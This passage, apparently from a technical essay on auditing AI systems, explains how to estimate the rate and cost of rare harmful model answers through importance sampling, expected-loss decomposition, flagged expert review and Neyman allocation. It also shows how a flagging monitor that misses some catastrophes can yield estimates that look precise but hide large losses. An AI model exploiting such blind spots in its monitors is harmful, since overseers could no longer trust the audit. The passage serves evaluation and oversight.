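This takes about 370 answers. A direct sample of that size would contain an answer that bad only about one time in ten. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, and report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

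The method needs a gradual scale of severity, because each stage starts from answers that are already somewhat bad. Answer length provides such a scale, but losses in the audit example are either ordinary or catastrophic. The worst ordinary errors may have nothing in common with a catastrophe, in which case the stages would lead only to worse ordinary errors.

The probability also refers to artificial prompts, which Eshra and colleagues generate by converting random numbers into words. This makes the distribution reproducible but unlike what users type. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

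### From a probability to a cost

Forecasts and importance sampling of this kind produce the probability of a harmful answer, and an expected loss requires a cost as well. Srivastava divides the expected loss from failures into three factors:

P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity, given a failure that caused harm.

If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests, one such answer in 50 leads to actual harm, and that harm costs 500,000 on average, the expected loss is 1 per request. Each factor needs its own evidence, because tests of the model don't measure how often people act on harmful answers or how much damage follows.

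The condition on the last factor matters because multiplying an average probability by an average severity over all requests can give an estimate that is far off if the two are related. Suppose a model receives two kinds of request equally often. It answers the first kind harmfully with probability 0.00019 and severity 1,000, and the second kind with probability 0.00001 and severity 1,000,000. The average probability is one in 10,000 and the average severity is about 500,000, so their product is about 50. The true expected loss is only about 5, because the model is less likely to answer the more dangerous kind harmfully. If the two probabilities were swapped, the true expected loss would be about 95.

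Importance sampling can avoid this problem by replacing h(x) in the formula with the loss from answer x. The best unsafe version would then produce each answer in proportion to its probability times its loss. This would still require assigning a loss to each answer.

### Directed expert review

If experts can recognise a catastrophe but have time to examine only 10,000 decisions, they should examine decisions that are more likely to be catastrophes rather than a random sample. Suppose that one decision in 100,000 is a catastrophe, and that a quick automatic score flags 1% of decisions, including every catastrophe. One in 1,000 flagged decisions is then a catastrophe, so experts who review 10,000 of them will find about ten, give or take three.

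The estimate has to allow for the selection. Divide the decisions into groups, and let W be the share of all decisions that belongs to a group. The estimated expected loss is the sum over all groups of

W × (average loss among the reviewed decisions in the group).

Ten catastrophes among 10,000 flagged decisions bring the average loss from catastrophes in that group to 1,000. Multiplying by 0.01, the share of all decisions that are flagged, gives 10 per decision overall. The standard error is about 3, compared with 31.6 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need a million reviews to do as well. This method is importance sampling, which weights each reviewed decision by its probability under random selection divided by its probability under the selection actually used.

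If the score misses a tenth of the catastrophes, the review finds about nine and the estimate for catastrophes falls to 9. That shortfall of 1 is well within the standard error of 3, so a reader could not detect it from the result.

Reviewing some of the other 99% of decisions does not help much. Only about one in a million of them is a missed catastrophe, so a sample of 10,000 contains none 99% of the time. The rule for clean samples then limits the contribution of missed catastrophes to about 300 per decision, the same limit the auditor had before anyone built a score. Directed review measures the loss from flagged decisions precisely, but the loss from the rest could still be large unless there is separate evidence that the score misses little.

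Even a score that identified catastrophes perfectly would not by itself determine their average loss. The audit example assumes that every catastrophe causes the same loss. If losses instead followed a Pareto law with α = 1.1, the worst tenth of catastrophes would account for 81% of the total, and a review that found ten catastrophes would include about one from that tenth.

### Dividing the reviews among groups

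The variance of the estimate is the sum over groups of W²σ²/m, where σ is the standard deviation of the losses in the group and m is the number of reviews it receives. One more review in a group reduces its term by about W²σ²/m². Moving reviews from one group to another helps until this reduction is equal in all groups, which happens when m is proportional to

W × σ.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. Large groups and groups with widely varying losses get more reviews. If reviews cost more in some groups than in others, the best allocation for a fixed budget is proportional to W × σ divided by the square root of the cost per review.

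Assuming everyday losses have a standard deviation of 1, a perfect score makes W × σ about 316 for the flagged decisions and 1 for the others, so the rule assigns 9,969 reviews to the flagged decisions and 31 to the rest. If the score misses a tenth of the catastrophes, W × σ becomes 300 for the flagged group and 995 for the others, and the best division is about 2,300 reviews for the flagged group and 7,700 for the others. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimate for several divisions.

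| Flagged decisions reviewed | Other decisions reviewed | Error if the score catches every catastrophe | Error if it misses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,969 | 31 | 3.2 | 179 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 | 14.7 |
| 2,300 | 7,700 | 6.6 | 12.9 |
| 10,000 chosen at random from all decisions | | 31.6 | 31.6 |

The figure of 179 comes almost entirely from the very rare case in which one of the 31 reviews finds a missed catastrophe and adds about 32,000 to the estimate. In nearly all other audits, the estimate is about 10, give or take 3, and looks just as reliable as it would with a perfect score. An equal split loses little precision whether or not the score is perfect, so it is a sensible choice when nobody knows whether it is.

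The rule needs the standard deviation of each group, and an auditor who estimates it from a clean sample of unflagged decisions will get about 1 whether or not the score misses catastrophes. Testing the score directly gives better evidence. Srivastava recommends measuring human reviewers with planted errors at a realistic workload, and an auditor can test a score the same way. If the score flags all 29 planted catastrophes, it misses at most 10% at 95% confidence. Unflagged catastrophes then add at most a ninth of what the flagged ones do, or about 1 per decision instead of 300. This holds only if the planted cases resemble the real ones, including kinds of catastrophe that nobody has seen yet.
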